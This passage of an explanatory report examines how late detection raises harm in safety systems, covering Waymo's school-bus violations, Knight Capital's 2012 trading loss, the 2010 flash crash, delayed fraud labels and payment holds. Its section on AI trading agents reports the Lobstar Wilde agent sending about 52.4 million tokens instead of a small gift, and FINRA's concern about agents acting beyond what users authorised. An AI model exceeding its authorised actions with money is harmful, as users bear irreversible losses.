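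People outside the company had also reported the problem. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened its investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it would stop operating while students were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested.

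In one case in the district's letter, which The Robot Report describes, a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 incidents occurred after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Waymo still declined to suspend service around schools, because it considered the recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

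Violations continued in January, and later that month the Austin district's count stood at about two dozen. At least one of the new violations happened because a remote agent gave the wrong answer, which Waymo's update could not prevent. The update stopped the software from prioritizing moving out of a bus's way, which was the cause identified in the recall. An engineer who checked only for that cause might have concluded that the repair had worked.

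In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. NHTSA will also examine what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

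Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the 25 school weeks after it. Most would have happened after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per mile would have fallen further. However, a drop in citations could also reflect violations that went uncited or schools closing for the summer. Judging the fix would require the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped school buses, before and after it.

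Still, the regulator's finding shows that the fix did not end the problem. Waymo had relied on the fix when it refused to restrict its service, so if the fix was incomplete, the refusal left students exposed while evidence was still being gathered.

### The overall crash record

Waymo defends itself mainly by comparing its cars with human drivers. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, a claim Rivers reports alongside the recalls. In Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says they have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo also considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The Austin incident supports the point that human drivers do this too, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

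The regulators are asking whether particular behaviours are dangerous and whether Waymo has corrected them. A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still have a serious weakness in a rare situation. Passing a school bus or entering a closed lane usually ends without a collision, so crash statistics include very few of these events.

If a car passes 24 stopped buses without hitting anyone, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the risk of a collision at about one in eight per pass. A true risk of one in 10,000 would also almost certainly produce no collision in 24 passes, but it could be unacceptable across a fleet that keeps repeating the mistake. The crash record is good evidence about the average danger of riding in or driving near these cars, but much weaker evidence about the danger to students getting off a bus or workers behind cones, who meet the cars in the conditions the recalls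 describe.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations. Until they publish their findings, it is unclear whether the car detected the child too late, responded poorly, or was in a situation where no car could have stopped in time.

A larger gap is that companies rarely publish successful interventions or near misses. Nearly all the cases above became public because something went visibly wrong, so they can show how defences fail but not how often they work. For example, eleven entries into closed lanes would mean a success rate of 99.9% if the cars had encountered 10,000 such lanes, but 89% if they had encountered 100.

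The evidence available to investigators also affects which failures they count. Austin's bus had cameras that record passing vehicles, but a car that almost hits someone on an ordinary street may leave evidence only in its operator's logs. Operators could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many stopped buses and closed lanes their cars encounter, how many the cars handle correctly, and how much time remains before the response deadline in each case.

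## What happened when financial systems detected or responded too late

Many bad payments and trades can be reversed, unlike a physical crash, but only for a limited time. The deadline for responding ranges from almost immediate to several months, depending largely on how the money moves.

### Who can still reverse a transfer

Settlement finality is the point after which a transfer remains legally valid even if one of the parties goes bankrupt. In practice, the chance of recovering the money can end before or after that point.

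| Transfer | When it becomes final | Who can still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The merchant usually has the money within days | The cardholder's bank, through a chargeback, for about 120 days in many disputes |
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | Only the recipient or the recipient's bank, if the money is still there |
| Bank transfer on hold | When the sending bank releases it | The sending bank, until the release |
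| US share trade | Usually one business day after the trade | The exchange, if the price was clearly an error and someone complains quickly |
| Blockchain transfer | When the network confirms it, within seconds to about an hour | Only the recipient, although the issuers of some tokens can freeze them |

A chargeback is a new payment in the opposite direction, which works because the card network's rules bind both banks.

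A share trade binds both sides as soon as the exchange matches their orders, even though the shares and money change hands later. A firm that buys shares by mistake can resell them, but only at the market price at the time, and it bears any loss.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 when a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes. The details come from a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

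The program was an order router called SMARS, which split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start that day. The code reused an on/off flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had traded enough shares, and did not retest the function.

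Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The staged rollout did not expose the mistake, presumably because no live order carried the flag until the exchange's programme began.

| New York time, 1 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts sending staff e-mails that name SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
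| 9:30 | The market opens, after 97 such e-mails, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| At the open | Senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while SMARS keeps trading, and remove the new code from the seven working servers, which activates Power Peg on those too |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

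The e-mails pointed to the fault 89 minutes before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no check comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it, which would have exposed the fault almost at once.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions appeared. Those positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, which would have exceeded the limit in about a second if they all passed through that account. But the limit was not connected to any system that could stop orders. Knight's main risk screen depended on a person watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

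The average loss was

$$\frac{\$460\text{ million}}{45\text{ minutes}}\approx\$10.2\text{ million a minute}.$$

At that rate, stopping SMARS after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved $409 million. This assumes that every minute cost the same, but each further minute usually costs more as the position grows. If the positions had grown steadily and the loss had grown with the square of their size, the first five minutes would have cost only about $6 million. If SMARS did most of its trading just after the market opened, those minutes would have cost more than $51 million.

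Staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing what was wrong with it, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so. They tried to repair the program while it was trading, and their attempted rollback spread the fault.

The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders beyond preset capital limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk used leftover test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

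### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions very briefly, first bought the contracts and then sold them, largely to each other. Their trading increased the volume, which made the fund manager's program sell faster.

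According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at CME, the futures exchange, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

The safeguard is meant to interrupt a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, explains that the pause gives new orders time to reach the exchange and trade against the stop-loss orders. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it, since prices turned while the original seller was still active. Low prices might still have attracted buyers without the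 pause, and a single event cannot rule that out.

The recovery was also incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting to trade. The pause did not cover individual shares, where buyers were becoming scarce at about the same time, and some shares traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. They cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from a reference price, so an investor who had sold at half the reference price still bore the loss.

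A five-second trading pause gives programs enough time to send new orders but doesn't give people enough time to find out why prices are falling. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. Regulators and exchanges also tested a five-minute halt for any S&P 500 stock that moved by 10% within five minutes.

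SMARS and the fund manager's program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The lessons about timing still apply to a learned trading model, because the loss depends on which orders leave the firm and for how long, however the program chooses them. A limit on outgoing orders therefore protects against both kinds of program. Finding the cause may take longer with a learned model, since there may be no faulty line of code, and this strengthens the case for stopping the program before investigating.

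### How a bank scores a payment

Fraud detection does use machine learning. A typical system for card payments works in a cycle:

1. The bank turns each payment into features, such as the amount, the merchant and the customer's total spending in that country over the past 24 hours.
2. A model converts the features into a score. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, put the limit for the real-time check at about 100 milliseconds.
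3. Two thresholds turn the score into a decision. The bank approves payments below the lower threshold, declines those above the upper one and holds the rest for review.
4. After the payment, slower models and human investigators look for fraud that the first check missed, and block the card if they confirm it.
5. Customers' disputes and completed investigations gradually reveal which payments were fraudulent.
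6. The bank retrains the model on these labels.

The real-time check misses much fraud because banks set it to avoid refusing honest customers. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Thieves often use a stolen card several times in quick succession, so blocking it after the first theft can still prevent later ones. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a model detected fraud better when it was also given the payments made just after the suspicious one. Those later payments help protect the card, but they come too late to stop the first payment.

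Fraud labels take much longer to arrive. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay for payments made through Ant International in April and May 2026. Of the fraud reports that had arrived by late October, 65.5% came within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60 days and 95% within 95 days. If the company had retrained its model on month-old payments, about a third of the fraud would still have been labeled legitimate.

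Banks may also never learn which declined payments were legitimate, because nobody disputes a payment that didn't go through. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period" and reports that confirming a possible problem can take six months or longer after it is detected.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old labels alone can't guarantee a model's current error rate. Two banks could have identical records so far, even if every payment one is now approving is honest and every payment the other is approving is fraudulent. A bank therefore has to assume a limit on how fast fraud can change.

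Deng's method audits a random sample of payments, calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate and adds an allowance for the age of the audits. Suppose a bank tolerates fraud in up to 0.5% of automatic approvals. Its audits are 60 days old on average and give an upper estimate of 0.3%. If the rate can rise by 0.002 percentage points a day, the total is 0.42% and automatic approval can continue. At 0.005 points a day, the total is 0.6%, so staff have to review the payments.

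Deng tested the method on three financial-crime datasets with simulated audits. It allowed automatic decisions in 67% to 84% of cases, but staff still had to review 24% to 46%, because they also audited some of the automatic decisions. These results assume that fraud doesn't change before the labels arrive, so a bank would have to automate fewer decisions if fraudsters adapted in that time.

### A burst of fraud before the labels arrived

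*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) shows the harm from delay in a study of payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It replayed nine weeks of transactions in order and withheld each week's labels until two weeks later. Of the 16,140 transactions, 813 were fraudulent, including 206 from one coordinated burst of small payments in the eighth week.

Tan and colleagues used a fixed conventional classifier as the baseline. They compared it with a version that they retrained periodically and with a language model that read each customer's recent transactions. They also tested the language model with rules that the system derived from earlier errors and checked against labels that had already arrived.

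| System | Additional frauds caught in the burst, out of 206 | Average time per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | 19 | Under 0.1 s |
| Language model with recent history | 79 | 1.44 s |
| Language model with history and rules | 86 | 1.45 s |

Retraining helped little because the burst was over before its labels arrived. The language model did not need those labels, since it could compare each payment with the customer's earlier behaviour. When it was given only the current payment, it caught fewer frauds than the fixed classifier over the whole nine weeks.

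The language model blocked about 6% of payments and the classifiers 5%, but the result held when Tan and colleagues let every system block 6%. Without the rules, the language model caught about nine fewer of the 55 high-value frauds than the fixed classifier, and with them it caught six more. The data came from one company and included only a sample of its honest payments, so the block rates do not describe its real traffic.

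The language model takes nearly 1.5 seconds per payment, too slow for the 100-millisecond check on a card payment. Tan and colleagues intend it for the risky or ambiguous cases that a faster model picks out. The payment system must be able to hold those payments while the language model checks them.

Late labels also distort the bank's view of how well its defence works. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites an experiment by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets, in which measured performance fell as labels took longer to arrive. The bank may therefore be using last month's performance to decide whether to restrict today's model.

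### Instant payments and holds

Banks in the euro area must offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. This leaves time for an automatic check, including one by a language model, but rarely for a person to review the payment. UK transfers also usually arrive within seconds, but since October 2024 a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, up to 72 hours longer than before. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

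The card data of Nguyen and colleagues shows roughly how much the additional time could help. If investigators confirmed fraudulent transfers at the same pace, they would find almost none within ten seconds and at least 30% within four days. They might do better with held payments, since they could review those first. A hold only helps if the bank suspects the payment, and it is especially useful when a scammer has persuaded the customer to send the money, because the bank can contact the customer before the transfer becomes final.

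Holds also delay legitimate payments, and a buyer whose transfer is stuck for four days could miss the completion date for a house purchase. Ant International's results indicate how many honest customers such a system can affect, although its interventions are not UK holds. The company intervenes in 0.5% of payments, or 5,000 in every million. In tests by Han and colleagues, the highest-scoring 0.5% of payments included 28% of the fraud in a digital-wallet business, 14% among small merchants and 10% on a shopping platform. Their precision figures imply that well over nine in ten of the selected payments were probably legitimate, as is usual when monitoring for rare events.

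A better model can reduce fraud without affecting a larger number of honest customers. When Ant International replaced its previous model, its overall loss rate was 37.9% lower at the same intervention rate. The company measured this itself, and some fraud may not yet have been reported.

A bank can also limit the delay by holding only payments where the expected loss justifies it, usually the larger ones. It should release each payment as soon as the customer or an investigator resolves the doubt, instead of holding it for the whole permitted period.

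### AI agents that can spend money

On 22 February 2026, a user of the social network X asked Lobstar Wilde, an AI trading agent that held its own cryptocurrency tokens, for a small donation. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created the agent. The intended gift was 52,439 tokens, but the agent sent about 52.4 million, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*. The transfer emptied the agent's holding.

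Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $250,000 (Finance Magnates) to about $442,000 (COIN360). The recipient sold them within roughly 15 minutes but received only $40,000 to $50,000 because there were few buyers. The sale proceeds are a better guide than the estimates to what the agent's owner could have raised by selling everything at once.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) lists the irreversibility of blockchain transfers among the risks. Once the network had confirmed the bot's transfer, even an immediate alarm would not have let the owner recover the tokens without the recipient's cooperation. Partnership on AI recommends checks before an agent acts, while it acts and across its steps, but only a check before the transfer could have prevented this loss. Requiring a person to approve any transfer above 1%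 of the holding would have been enough, provided the agent could not change that rule.

The market-access rule makes brokers apply such limits outside the program that chooses the trades. Some services for AI agents leave the limits to the user. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched a system through which agents can trade on customers' accounts. It has no built-in loss limits, according to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (2026), although users can set limits on subaccounts. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) warns that users are responsible for an agent's mistakes, so a user who forgets to set limits may also have to bear the loss.

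Regulators have begun to respond. Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has told firms to look closely at AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended or authorised. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England says in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes.

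Breeden also asks whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A circuit breaker pauses a market after a large price move, while a kill switch cuts off a particular program or firm. The Bank has not decided to introduce such a safeguard. It is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations to learn which features of AI agents could make them herd.

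### When many firms stop at once

Kill switches could make a crisis worse if many firms used them at the same time. A trading program that stops selling also stops buying, so the remaining sellers have fewer buyers. In the flash crash, many firms' automated systems paused in response to the sudden price moves. According to FOW, resting buy orders for a large S&P 500 fund had fallen to a quarter of their morning level by the time CME paused the futures market. With so few buy orders, even ordinary sales could push prices down sharply.

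Halting the whole market stops selling, but investors may rush to sell before the halt. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule.

These risks are a weak reason not to stop a single faulty program. SMARS normally handled about 1% of US share trading, so disconnecting it would have removed few buyers. Keeping it connected distorted prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Shutting down SMARS alone would also have done less damage than shutting down the whole firm, which handled ten times as much trading.

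The objection is much stronger if many firms rely on the same AI model. A fault could then trigger all their kill switches within seconds, and each firm's sensible decision to stop would leave the others with fewer buyers. Firms could reduce this risk by switching to a simple fallback that doesn't depend on the faulty model and keeps offering to trade in small amounts. If there are still too few buyers, the exchange can pause trading for everyone, which at least gives firms time to restart or replace their programs.
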